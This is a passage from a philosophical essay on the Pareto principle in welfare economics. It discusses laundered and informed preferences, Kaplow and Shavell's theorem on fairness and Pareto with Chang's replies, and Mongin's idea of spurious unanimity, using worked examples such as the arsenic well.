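The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive their rights. Prude could then promise to read the book in return for Lewd's promise not to. Step 2 no longer holds, because Prude would rather trade his right than use it. Sen objected that whenever personal rights conflict with the Pareto principle, this solution sacrifices the rights. He also doubted that Lewd could make sure Prude read the book. Chang replies that a trade may be desirable even if it's hard to enforce, and that it's illiberal to stop two adults from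 making a contract they both want.

This is a good defence of letting them trade. But a contract gets its authority from the agreement, just as the contractor got permission to cut down the tree from the residents' meeting. The defence does not show that Prude reading the book was already better before the two men agreed to anything.

### Which preferences do people want to count?

Sen's own proposal keeps the rights and restricts the unanimity test. In a 1976 article that Chang discusses, Sen distinguishes the preferences people have from the ones they want counted in deciding what is socially better. His "conditional Pareto principle" applies only to the latter.

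Suppose Lewd respects other people's rights. He would still be delighted if Prude read the book, but he thinks what Prude reads is none of his business and doesn't want his delight to count. Step 3 then fails, because the preferences that count no longer unanimously favour Prude reading it. The other two steps rank Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it last, so one person with this attitude is enough to break the cycle.

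Chang suggests that the conditional principle may just be the ordinary one applied to what people prefer after taking their political convictions into account. But the two seem to differ, because Lewd could prefer, all things considered, that Prude read the book and still think that this preference should not influence the social ranking.

The conditional principle relies on people's restraint. If Vera and Otto want their spite to count, it ranks (3, 3) above (5, 5), as preference-Pareto does. Sen also considered letting an outsider decide which parts of a person's preferences should count, whether or not that person consents.

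### Laundering

The political theorist Robert Goodin calls this "laundering" preferences. Laundering removes certain preferences before anyone counts them, unlike rights, which block certain outcomes however many people want them. Goodin, the economist John Harsanyi and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin all defend some form of laundering, but they disagree about which preferences to remove.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi separates a person's moral preferences, which give everyone's interests equal weight, from the personal preferences that guide everyday behaviour. Only personal preferences count towards social utility, and they usually include special concern for family and friends. He first corrects them for false beliefs, careless reasoning and strong passing emotions. He then excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive the correction.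 He argues that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another out of malice.

Harsanyi's theory needs this exclusion. It defines social utility as the sum of individual utilities, and if Vera's and Otto's spiteful scores are included unchanged, the sum is (w₁ − 2w₂) + (w₂ − 2w₁) = −(w₁ + w₂). An evaluator who maximised this sum would minimise total wellbeing. But Harsanyi also adopts a Pareto axiom, which he calls "hardly objectionable" and states for personal preferences in general. Read literally, the axiom requires the evaluator to prefer (3, 3) to (5, 5). It is compatible with the exclusion only if it applies to the preferences left after laundering.

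Dworkin excludes far more preferences. He distinguishes personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern their assignment to others. A white applicant to a segregated law school may favour segregation because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin excludes all external preferences, even affectionate ones. Harsanyi later agreed that utilitarians should do the same.

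Dworkin's reason is equality. In an article on university admissions in The New York Review of Books, he describes a right to be treated with the same concern and respect as anyone else. If one child is dying from a disease that only makes the other uncomfortable, a parent does not show equal concern by tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine. External preferences threaten this right because they make a person's prospects depend on how much others like her. Suppose Ben and Cora each care about Ana's wellbeing as much as their own but not about each other's, and Ana cares only about her own. In a sum of all three people's scores, Ana's wellbeing counts three times, while Ben's and Cora's each count once.

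Dworkin called counting external preferences "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out looks more like undercounting the people who hold them. Chang agrees that the phrase begs the question, since counting these preferences is double counting only if they should not count. But he accepts excluding them in conflicts between people, because an observer committed to equal concern would give no weight to an interest based on unequal concern.

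Goodin tries, as far as possible, to justify laundering preferences by appealing to people's own preferences. Someone may wish she did not envy her sister, and an evaluator who ignores the envy respects that wish. People might also agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if everyone else does the same. An evaluator who consults preferences out of concern for people may have reason to ignore those that conflict with that concern.

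The example of Vera and Otto shows the limits of the first two justifications. They may have no wish to be less spiteful, and they would not agree to set their spite aside, because that would give them (5, 5) and both prefer (3, 3). Goodin must therefore rely on the argument from the purpose of consulting preferences, which is close to Harsanyi's appeal to goodwill.

### Does laundering restore agreement?

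The table shows which option each test ranks higher. The column for Harsanyi follows his original proposal, which keeps affectionate preferences.

| Case | All preferences | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Welfare-Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite: (3, 3) or (5, 5) | (3, 3) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Affection: (4, 9) or (6, 5) | (4, 9) | (4, 9) | No ranking | No ranking |
| Chapel: restore it at (3, 3) or let it collapse at (5, 5) | Restore it | Restore it | Let it collapse, if love of the chapel is external | Let it collapse |

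Harsanyi's version settles the case of spite, where the two principles contradicted each other, and Dworkin's also settles the case of affection. The chapel is harder for Dworkin, because a wish that a building survive concerns neither one's own enjoyment nor what other people get. The two principles agree in all three cases only if we remove every preference that isn't about one's own wellbeing. The unanimity test is then welfare-Pareto, with preferences used only as evidence of what is good for people. It is no longer preference-Pareto, because it ranks (5, 5) above (3, 3) when everyone prefers (3, 3). It could still go wrong about the smoker, whose preference concerns only his own life.

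Laundering can also create disagreement. Suppose two farmers enjoy each other's misfortunes so much that both would be happier if their barns burned down. A hedonist who accepts welfare-Pareto must rank burning both barns as better, and the farmers prefer it too. An evaluator who excludes malice therefore departs from both the welfare and the preference principles. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Chang quotes, explains how this can be reasonable. Excluding an antisocial preference need not imply that satisfying it would be bad for the person who has it, only that society has no duty to satisfy it.

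Economists hoped to avoid comparisons between people, and laundering still lets them. Once Vera's and Otto's spite is gone, each prefers (5, 5), so nobody has to weigh her gain against his. But the evaluator must now judge people's motives, including resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list. Workers whose employer has cheated them might all want the firm to close, even though they would lose their jobs, rather than let him keep the profits. Their motive may be malice or a concern for justice. Harsanyi admits that a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate would be a major step forward for utilitarianism.

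Dworkin's rule requires fewer judgements of this kind, but it removes generous preferences along with hostile ones. Michael Winger, a lawyer, pointed out in a letter to the magazine about Dworkin's article that arguments for welfare programmes and charity must depend on external preferences. Dworkin's rule excludes the rich residents' support for the clinic, so the unanimity test no longer ranks the clinic. Dworkin would also exclude an ascetic's preference for consuming less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would count it as a benefit if the ascetic consumed more against her will.

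The case for excluding affection is weaker when testing for unanimity than when adding up scores. Ana's popularity gives her an unfair advantage over Cora in a sum, but the evaluator adds nothing up when all the residents want the clinic, and the rich are giving away their own money. Chang therefore counts external preferences when everyone agrees and excludes them when preferences conflict, as part of a wider theory of fairness. This gives a plausible result for the clinic, but it also ranks (3, 3) above (5, 5) for the spiteful neighbours. Respect for their autonomy seems a better reason to leave them alone than to call (3, 3) the better outcome.

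An evaluator also needs evidence of people's motives, which some behaviour hides. Dufwenberg and colleagues show that if a person's ranking of her own goods does not depend on what others have, and she always wants more for herself, she buys exactly what a purely self-interested person would. Her purchases therefore reveal her internal preferences but not any spite or affection. Votes mix internal and external preferences, which is why Dworkin thinks democracies need rights to protect people from decisions that probably rest on external ones. A unanimous vote for the clinic would not show whether the rich residents wanted to help the poor or merely wanted fewer sick people on their own streets.

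## Does rejecting welfarism mean making everyone worse off?

An evaluator who launders preferences no longer ranks outcomes solely by what people prefer, and one who cares about fairness may not rank them solely by wellbeing either. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue that such evaluators cannot keep the Pareto principle. According to their theorem, a social ranking that depends on something besides people's utilities, and that varies continuously with the amount of some good, must sometimes place one state above another that everyone strictly prefers. They conclude that nobody who accepts the Pareto principle can give independent weight to ideas such as making the punishment fit the crime or rewarding merit.

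### The proof

Suppose Asha has carelessly sunk Bram's boat. Under a rule called Compensation, she pays him for it. Under a rule called Insurance, she pays the same sum to the state as a fine, and a public fund buys Bram a new boat. Both people have a utility of 10 under either rule. An evaluator believes in corrective justice, the principle that wrongdoers should repair the losses they cause. She scores each rule by adding the two utilities, plus 4 if the wrongdoer pays the victim, so Compensation scores 24 and Insurance scores 20.

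Now suppose the public fund becomes cheaper to run, and the saving raises Asha's and Bram's utilities to 11 each. Cheaper Insurance scores 22, still below Compensation's 24, but both people prefer it to Compensation. The evaluator therefore violates weak Pareto, as she would for any saving that raised each person's utility by less than 2. *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000) gives a similar example without numbers, in which the saving might be a penny per person.

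The general proof has the same structure:

1. If a ranking depends on something besides utilities, there must be two states, V and W, in which everyone has the same utility but V scores higher. Otherwise equal utilities would always produce equal scores, and the ranking would depend on utilities alone. Let r be the difference between the two scores.
2. Take a good that everyone wants more of, and give each person in W a little extra. Call the resulting state W⁺.
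3. By continuity, a small enough extra amount changes the score by less than r, so W⁺ still scores lower than V.
4. Everyone has more utility in W⁺ than in W, and therefore more than in V. Everyone prefers W⁺ to V, but V ranks higher.

The theorem guarantees a conflict but not a large one. In the boat example, Asha and Bram each lose less than 2.

*The Conflict Between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell 1999) gives a related argument that does not assume continuity. Suppose all drivers are equally likely to cause an accident or to suffer one, and all face the same costs. Any accident rule then has the same expected effect on everyone. If an evaluator chooses a rule because it is fair when another would produce more utility, she makes everyone's prospects worse.

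### Worse off by which measure?

Kaplow and Shavell's 1999 paper proves that a ranking that depends on anything other than people's utility numbers violates a Pareto principle. The proof works whatever those numbers measure. The ranking violates preference-Pareto if they represent preferences and welfare-Pareto if they represent wellbeing. The paper describes supporters of fairness as willing to "reduce the well-being of every person in society", but only a violation of welfare-Pareto means that everyone is worse off in the higher-ranked state.

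Suppose two households don't know that one of two water pipes contains lead. They are indifferent between the pipes until the water company offers a small rebate on the leaded one.

| State | Preference scores | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-free pipe | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Leaded pipe | (10, 10) | (6, 6) |
| Leaded pipe with rebate | (11, 11) | (7, 7) |

An evaluator who adds up wellbeing scores the lead-free pipe at 20 and the leaded pipe with the rebate at 14, and therefore chooses the lead-free pipe. Both households prefer the leaded pipe with the rebate, so she violates preference-Pareto, as the theorem implies. But her choice leaves each household better off by 3. She cares about nothing except wellbeing, and she counts as a non-welfarist under the theorem only because "utility" there means preference.

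The same proof also applies to an evaluator who relies only on preferences. Suppose everyone in a town prefers a free tonic to tap water because they believe it prevents colds, so the evaluator ranks the tonic higher. In fact, the two are equally good for everyone's wellbeing. The waterworks then adds a mineral to the tap water that slightly improves everyone's health, and nobody notices. Preferences stay the same, so she still ranks the tonic higher, although tap water is now better for everyone. Economists who rank policies by preferences alone therefore face the same charge that Kaplow and Shavell bring against believers in fairness.

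Hockett warns against this kind of shift in meaning. He argues that the Pareto principle needs a prior standard for what counts as "better off", and that an evaluator must use the same standard to decide who is worse off. A critic uses two standards if they use preferences to show that the principle is violated and then describe the result as a loss of wellbeing.

Hockett (2007), in *The Impossibility of a Prescriptive Paretian*, also makes the more ambitious claim that nobody can recommend policies while letting preferences alone determine the social ranking. Preferences do not settle whose preferences to include or how to combine them. Most welfare theorists leave out animals, for example, and need a principle to justify this. Such a principle applies even to people who would prefer a different one, just as a speed limit applies to drivers who would prefer to go faster. Hockett adds that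 anyone who recommends policies on the basis of a principle must think that acting on it makes the world better. Their full ranking of states then depends on more than preferences and can conflict with what everyone prefers.

Hockett is right that preferences cannot choose the rule for combining preferences, as Broome also argues. His further step is less convincing, because a utilitarian can believe her principle is correct without thinking that a world with more utilitarians is better, unless their presence makes people happier. She uses the principle to rank states, but she need not value the principle itself as part of those states. In any case, Hockett is criticizing the Pareto principle defined over preferences. An evaluator who judges both gains and losses by wellbeing can keep the version defined over wellbeing.

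### Mistaken and malicious preferences

Kaplow and Shavell hold that wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, but they do not base the theorem on that view. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, quotes a note from their 2002 book saying that an analyst with a different conception of wellbeing can use that instead. "Worse off" then means worse off by the analyst's conception. This lets them address mistaken preferences, since the analyst could use informed preferences, or health, in place of what people actually want. But the theorem then provides no reason to respect the households' preference for the leaded pipe.

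They are less willing to set aside malicious preferences. In their 2000 paper, they point out that an evaluator who excludes every preference about other people must ignore even the enjoyment of conversation and companionship. Some hostile attitudes are also useful, because people often behave better when they expect others to disapprove. Ignoring a sadist's pleasure could backfire, because he would seem worse off than he is. A rule that favours the badly off might then give him more money, which he could spend on cruelty.

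These are good reasons for caution about laundering. Kaplow and Shavell also suggest, in a passage that Chang cites, that a sadist's gain will usually be smaller than other people's losses. But this does not apply to the spiteful neighbours Vera and Otto. If utility means preference satisfaction, both gain from the move to (3, 3), and nobody else loses.

### When utility is wellbeing

If the numbers in the boat example measure wellbeing, Asha and Bram are worse off under Compensation than under Cheaper Insurance. The evaluator who prefers Compensation therefore violates welfare-Pareto, and she cannot defend herself by pointing to a confusion between preferences and wellbeing.

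She might accept this consequence. Taggart doubts that anyone who thinks something besides wellbeing can make a state better has much reason to accept weak Pareto. This is plausible for the medieval chapel, whose admirers may value it for its own sake, but less so for corrective justice, which seems to matter at least partly for the sake of victims. Compensation leaves Bram, the victim, worse off too. Kaplow and Shavell note in their 2000 paper that many ideas of fairness seem to come from concern for the people who would lose.

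Taggart's other objection is that the theorem compares states, whereas Kaplow and Shavell draw conclusions about policies. The evaluator may think Compensation is the better state and still believe officials should adopt whichever rule both parties want. She is committed to making them worse off only if she also thinks officials must always bring about the best available state. Many people who believe in fairness reject that view, and Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that most ideas of fairness are not only about consequences. Taggart adds that the choice would never arise in practice because it requires an infinitely divisible good. This goes too far, since a saving worth 1 to each person was enough to produce the conflict between Asha and Bram.

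### Chang's ranking

Chang keeps both fairness and the Pareto principle by giving up continuity. He imagines that everyone has a right to the fairest available state, but that people can waive this right if they all prefer something else.

His procedure starts with a fairness score such as the evaluator's. Any state that everyone prefers to the highest-scoring state ranks above it, and other lower-scoring states rank below it. The procedure then repeats within each group. The table applies it to the boat example and adds an option, Lopsided Insurance, which benefits Bram at Asha's expense.

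| State | Utilities (Asha, Bram) | Fairness score | Chang's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper Insurance | (11, 11) | 22 | 1 |
| Compensation | (10, 10) | 24 | 2 |
| Lopsided Insurance | (8, 15) | 23 | 3 |
| Insurance | (10, 10) | 20 | 4 |

This ranking never places a state above one that everyone prefers. It is still not welfarist, because it ranks Compensation above Insurance even though each person's utility is the same in both. The theorem does not apply to it because it violates continuity. If each person's utility in Insurance rose by 0.01, Insurance would rank above Compensation.

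Kaplow and Shavell reply that fairness then has almost no weight, since a billionth of a cent for each person could outweigh any amount of injustice. They point out that their proof applies even if the evaluator would trade fairness against savings at a trillion to one. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, answers that savings can outweigh fairness in this way only when everyone gains. Lopsided Insurance has the highest total utility, but it ranks below Compensation because it would make Asha worse off.

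Chang's argument is stronger. Weak Pareto requires that a billionth of a cent for everyone outweigh any injustice when utilities are otherwise equal, so someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the Pareto principle as well as Chang's version of fairness. Requiring continuity would also exclude some purely welfarist rules, such as the rule that compares the worst-off people first and considers the next worst-off only to break a tie. That rule ranks (5, 9) above (5, 7) but below (5.01, 7.01).

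Independence raises a harder problem for Chang. It requires that the ranking of two states not depend on which other states are available. If Compensation becomes impossible, Lopsided Insurance has the highest remaining fairness score, and there is no remaining state that both people prefer to it. Chang's procedure therefore ranks it above Cheaper Insurance, reversing the earlier order. Kaplow and Shavell call this sort of reversal absurd and add that people might spend money to make an option available just to change how other options are ranked.

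Chang replies that rights work this way. While Compensation is available, Asha is entitled to it, and she would give it up for Cheaper Insurance but not for Lopsided Insurance. Once it is unavailable, she no longer has that entitlement to give up. This seems a good account of what Asha may refuse, but it is harder to see why losing her bargaining position should make Lopsided Insurance a better state.

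If Chang's ranking uses people's actual preferences, it also reflects their errors. Both households prefer the leaded pipe with the rebate, so it would come first even if the fairness score measured only wellbeing. Chang notes that one could instead state the Pareto principle for "true" preferences, which might justify paternalistic intervention. An evaluator could also run his procedure with wellbeing in place of preference, and it would then never rank a state above one that was better for everyone.

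### One society or many

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment published under the same title as the 2001 paper, make a narrower objection. They accept the theorem for a single society with one fixed set of individual utility functions. But in social choice theory, welfarism also requires the same rule for combining utilities whatever those functions are. The theorem does not establish this without further assumptions, including independence and transitivity. (A transitive ranking cannot run in a circle, as the one in Sen's liberal paradox does.)

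Suppose one country ranks its options by total utility, while another gives extra weight to the utility of the poor because rich families stole their land. Each country's ranking depends only on its people's utilities, so neither has to violate the Pareto principle. But the theft, which is not a fact about utility, explains why the countries use different rules.

In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree with this point but call it irrelevant to their purpose, because people who think punishments should fit crimes want this to matter within each society, not merely in the choice of a formula for combining utilities. This reasonably defends the theorem, but it leaves considerable room for fairness in how gains and losses are divided. An evaluator could let a past theft determine how much extra weight Bram's utility receives relative to Asha's and still favour every change that benefited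 them both.

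## Uninformed preferences

A village can afford a pump for only one of its two wells. Well A is two minutes' walk from the square and well B is ten. Every villager believes both wells are clean and so prefers well A. But well A contains arsenic, which has no taste or smell and will slowly make them all ill. The shorter walk doesn't make up for the illness, so well B is better for each of them.

The villagers all want what is good for themselves, without spite or self-sacrifice, but they are all mistaken about the same fact. Ordinary preference-Pareto (here called actual-preference Pareto) ranks well A higher. Welfare-Pareto ranks well B higher. Informed-preference Pareto, which is based on what people would prefer if they knew the relevant facts, also ranks well B higher, as long as every villager would choose the longer walk over the arsenic.

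A nurse then tests the water and tells everyone the result. The table shows which well each principle ranks higher before and after the test. The last row covers a variant in which pumping well B would damage the village's old burial ground, and the villagers would rather fall ill than let that happen.

| Situation | Actual-preference Pareto | Informed-preference Pareto | Welfare-Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
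| The villagers believe both wells are clean | Well A | Well B | Well B |
| They learn about the arsenic and change their minds | Well B | Well B | Well B |
| They learn about the arsenic and still prefer well A, to protect the graves | Well A | Well A | Well B |

When the nurse tells the villagers that well A is poisonous and their preferences change, only the ranking under actual-preference Pareto changes. This principle therefore implies that well A was better before the villagers found out, even though its water was just as poisonous then.

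A defender of actual preferences could reply that the villagers never preferred well A. They already preferred a long walk with clean water to a short walk with arsenic, and those are the outcomes the council is choosing between. Roberto Fumagalli's *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* cites a similar distinction, drawn by Daniel Hausman, between "basic" preferences, which do not depend on beliefs about what the options are like, and preferences that do. This reply works well for arsenic, but only because the villagers already have a view about being poisoned. Few people have compared an extra eight minutes' walk with a small risk of cancer in thirty years, so in that case the evaluator has to ask what they would prefer if they thought about it.

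### What informed-preference Pareto requires

Let x Qᵢ y mean that person i would prefer x to y if she had accurate information about the relevant features of both options and made no errors of reasoning in comparing them. The weak form of informed-preference Pareto is then:

If x Qᵢ y for every i, then x is socially better than y.

The strong form replaces actual preferences with these hypothetical ones in the same way.

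The principle can count a preference that nobody has, so a council that pumps well B on this basis cannot claim that the villagers agreed to it. The council could usually get their agreement by telling them about the arsenic, which would also test the prediction about what they would prefer.

The definition does not specify how much a person must know. Fumagalli distinguishes informed preferences, which people can form with accurate information and careful judgement, from ideal preferences, which they would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Informed preferences may rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent. How much information they require can vary with the person and the choice.

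What counts as information is also limited. Greaves and Lederman point out that a preference theory cannot rely on conditions that depend on prior claims about what is objectively better for someone. The nurse may tell the villagers what arsenic does to the body and how often. But the evaluator may not require them to accept that health matters more than a short walk, because her own view of wellbeing would then determine the result.

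### Is there a fully informed point of view?

The philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton tied a person's good to what she would want if she were fully informed. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. The writer Gwern summarizes the argument online, in *Against utilitarianism*, as a series of options, each with its own problem.

Suppose Mira, one of the villagers, must choose between staying in the village and moving to a distant city. If she learns about the two lives only from descriptions, she will miss whatever a person can learn only by living them. She might instead live both lives in turn and remember them. But after thirty years in the city, she can no longer find out what it is like to be content in the village without having known anything else. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience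 each as it would really be, but she might prefer the village when she lives there and the city when she lives there. Someone would still have to weigh these conflicting judgements, and Mira could not do so in either life because she would remember only that one.

Gwern replies that the argument assumes a fully informed judge must never be wrong. If the judge can make mistakes, she can also do without some of the information. The philosopher Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, similarly suggests that a theory requiring less information might escape the objection. This seems right about the wells. Mira needs to know how much arsenic is in the water, what it does and how far she would have to walk, and she can learn this without living another life. Sobel's argument is more troubling for a choice that would change how everyone lives, such as moving the village to make way for a reservoir.

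Another difficulty is that an informed person may want different things for herself. Suppose the council has money for either a warning sign at well A or a bench in the square. Mira needs the sign because she doesn't know about the arsenic in the well. If she were fully informed, she would prefer the bench, since she would have no use for the sign.

Many theorists therefore treat the informed Mira as an adviser and ask what she would want for the real Mira. According to Fumagalli, even critics such as Sobel regard this as an improvement. But Don Loeb objects that a fully informed adviser would be so different from the person she advises that her wishes might have little to do with that person's good. Connie Rosati adds that the person might not recognise the adviser's judgements as authoritative. Sobel suggests that an adviser who had seen so much might find her ordinary self's life so poor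 that she wished it would end.

These objections depend on how much the adviser knows. After reading the nurse's report, Mira is the same person with one more belief, and she would easily recognise her new preference as her own. Requiring less information therefore answers Loeb and Rosati as well as Sobel. But the evaluator must then decide which facts are relevant. If a fact is relevant whenever it would change someone's preference, a gruesome story about the man who dug well B might count, even though it doesn't affect anyone's life now. If only facts that bear on people's wellbeing are relevant, the evaluator needs some idea of what wellbeing is before she can work out anyone's informed preference.

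### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli largely accepts the case against ideal preferences and defends only informed ones. Critics object that economists cannot work out what people's informed preferences would be, especially when their choices are inconsistent. He answers that such inconsistencies are rarely so widespread that economists can infer nothing about informed preferences. Economists can ask people about hypothetical choices, use factual questions to check whether they understand the options, and track their eye movements to see what they have noticed. If someone's willingness to pay for something varies with how the question is worded, economists may still be able to find its upper and lower limits.

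Such limits are often enough to test for unanimity. If each villager's dislike of the longer walk, even at its highest plausible level, is too weak to outweigh the arsenic, all of them would prefer well B. The evaluator does not need to know exactly how strong each villager's dislike would be.

Hausman and McPherson, who treat preferences only as evidence of wellbeing, object more fundamentally that preferring something cannot make it better for a person, whatever conditions the preference meets. Fumagalli replies that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to serve people's welfare better than satisfying ill-informed or inconsistent ones. He admits that some cases are disputed, such as informed preferences about matters that seem unrelated to a person's own life, but notes that other theories of welfare face disputed cases too.

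This is a good reason to trust informed preferences more than uninformed ones, but Hausman and McPherson could agree with it, since informed preferences can be better evidence of wellbeing without constituting it. Fumagalli's better argument, which comes from Sarch, is that the evidential view also depends on some theory of wellbeing. Both sides therefore need a further argument about what wellbeing is.

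### Starting from choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid these disputes by relying on what people choose, without asking what they really want. They describe each decision by the available options and the "ancillary conditions". These are features of the situation, such as the order of a list or the time of the decision, that may affect the choice but that the evaluator does not regard as relevant to it.

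The central relation, P*, ranks x above y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, counting only the decisions that the evaluator regards as a suitable guide to her welfare. If in those decisions she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, P* does not rank them.

P* cannot contain a cycle. If it ranked well A above well B, well B above well C, and well C above well A, a person offered all three could choose none of them, because a higher-ranked well would always be available. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something from the set. They also prove that any ranking that makes more comparisons than P* must sometimes overrule a person's choice.

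Some choices are poor guides, however. American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know traffic comes from the right, and many have been injured or killed. Suppose a visitor steps out in front of a car when she has looked only left, but waits when she has looked right. P* does not rank stepping out and waiting, because she has chosen each when both were available. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the first choice as "suspect" and set it aside, because she was not paying attention to information she had. Waiting then ranks above stepping out, based on her remaining choices. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that conflicts with choices that are not suspect.

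Whether this helps the villagers depends on why they are wrong. Suppose the nurse has pinned her results beside the pump, but nobody has read them. The villagers choose well A, but they would choose well B if they read the results. The evaluator can set aside their choice of well A, as she did the pedestrian's choice, and rank well B higher.

But if nobody has tested the water, no available information distinguishes well A from a clean well. Bernheim and Rangel define the options by the information available to the person choosing, so the villagers have overlooked nothing, and their choice of well A is not a mistake in this sense. An evaluator who secretly had a test result could ask what the villagers would choose if they knew it, but she would then be applying informed-preference Pareto.

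Bernheim and Rangel also use P* to generalise the idea of a Pareto optimum. In the weak form, an option is optimal if no other feasible option ranks above it by P* for every person. Such an option always exists, because any option that even one person would choose from the whole feasible set qualifies.

P* may leave many pairs of options unranked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would accept for it, while others chose between a mug and money. The median value was $7.12 for the first group and $3.12 for the second. Someone whose own valuation differed in this way would refuse to sell the mug for $5, but would choose $5 over the mug if offered either. P* would not rank the mug against the $5.

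The problem is worse in a group. Suppose that 59 of 60 villagers always choose well B over a third well, and the last villager picks whichever the ballot lists first. Well B and the third well are then equally optimal. A villager with no settled view can block an improvement as effectively as one who objects to it. Bernheim and Rangel accept such gaps as a consequence of respecting choice. An evaluator can fill some of them by setting aside more choices as suspect, but each time she needs a reason to think that the person failed to process information properly.

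### A rational agent inside the person?

Infante and colleagues doubt that correcting people's errors would always reveal a hidden preference. They criticise "preference purification", in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen without them. In their view, this assumes that each person contains a perfectly rational agent with a complete set of preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

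Infante and colleagues base their main example on a cafeteria described by Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler. A customer, Joe, chooses cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is there. Sunstein and Thaler would judge his choices by what he would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but shares Joe's feelings.

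SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit would be. These facts might not settle which is better for Joe overall. If they don't, SuperReasoner can follow an inclination to take whatever is at the front without reasoning badly. His choices would then depend on which item is at the front, as Joe's do, and Joe would have no purified preference between cake and fruit. SuperReasoner could adopt a fixed preference to be consistent, but he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and it is hard to see why an arbitrary choice would show what Joe wants.

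People can know all the facts and still violate expected utility theory, a standard theory of rational choice, as a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais shows. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. The theory does not allow both preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage had both, and gave up the second after restating the gambles as lottery tickets. Infante and colleagues agree that he found a consistent view he could accept, but doubt that it was the only correct one or that he had held it all along.

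They allow that some errors are much clearer. Someone who buys the same electricity at a higher price because the tariffs are confusing has presumably made a mistake. Choosing a well with arsenic over an otherwise identical one without it would be similar. But suppose the dose is tiny and the clean well is farther away. The villagers choose the longer walk when the nurse states the risk over a lifetime and the shorter walk when she states it per year. They have the same information either way, and it may not determine a single informed preference. If it doesn't, informed-preference Pareto would leave the wells unranked.

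Fumagalli answers that an informed preference only has to meet conditions of information and consistency, and need not be seen as the product of a separate rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues similarly that purification makes sense without an inner agent if rationality is understood as structural rather than procedural. These replies remove the need for an agent inside Joe, but they do not give him a preference between cake and fruit, since he could make his choices consistent by always taking cake or by always taking fruit.

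The criticism is less damaging to Bernheim and Rangel, because they leave options unranked when choices still conflict. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim rejects the assumption that people have "true preferences" to be discovered, and thinks people probably form overall judgements only when they need to choose or answer a question. Infante and colleagues would allow economists to remove inconsistencies from data for practical purposes, provided they do not claim to correct anyone's errors. They also mention Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by people's opportunities without referring to preferences.

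### Preferences or wellbeing?

Correcting the villagers' beliefs gives a sensible answer about the wells, but the result may no longer be a principle about preferences. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, the philosopher David Enoch compares corrected preferences to a watch. People charge a watch's battery so that it will show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the right time were whatever the watch showed, a low battery would not matter. Similarly, if well A were better for the villagers just because they preferred it, there would be no reason to correct their beliefs first. The correction seems to assume that their preferences should match something else, such as their wellbeing.

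A preference theorist has a good reply when people are mistaken about the means to their ends. Greaves and Lederman describe misinformed preferences as defective even by the person's own standards. In the lead pipe example, an evaluator can correct the error by appealing to people's own wish for clean water, without taking any view about what is good for them.

This reply also covers aims that have nothing to do with wellbeing. Informed villagers who would rather be ill than damage the burial ground are not mistaken about how to protect it, so informed-preference Pareto ranks well A higher, although well B is better for each of them. In this broad form, the principle remains about preferences, but it still has the problems that ignorance did not cause. For example, it would rank (3, 3) above (5, 5) even though Vera and Otto know exactly how much worse off their spite will make them.

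An evaluator could avoid this by counting only informed preferences about people's own lives. As with laundering, her principle would then be welfare-Pareto, and she would be correcting people's preferences to find out about their wellbeing.

Villagers who know all about the arsenic might also prefer well A simply because they hate walking. An evaluator who accepts informed-preference Pareto must then rank well A higher. If the villagers can explain the risk correctly, and she says they misunderstand it only because they still choose well A, she is judging their preference by what she thinks is good for them.

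## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs or reasons

The villagers who preferred well A all made the same mistake. People can also agree on an option because their beliefs contradict each other, so they cannot all be right. Mongin's term "spurious unanimity" covers these cases and others in which people's values conflict. He wrote his paper on it in 1997 but published it only in 2015, when economists were already using the idea to judge financial bets.

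### The bridge

Mongin imagines a poor country, L, with old crafts, simple farming and peaceful customs. Its neighbour across the river, T, has grown rich quickly at the expense of its traditions and environment. An international organisation will pay for a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree. One group in L expects the bridge to bring a large influx of products, people and techniques from T, and hopes they will end the old way of life. The other group thinks L is too small to interest T's businesses. It expects the bridge to make life a little more convenient for the poor and leave the old way of life intact, so everyone in L wants the bridge.

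Preference-Pareto ranks building the bridge higher, but Mongin thinks the organisation should give this agreement no weight, because an evaluator cannot adopt both groups' reasons. She might still favour the bridge, but only by siding with one group about T's intentions or about the value of the old way of life.
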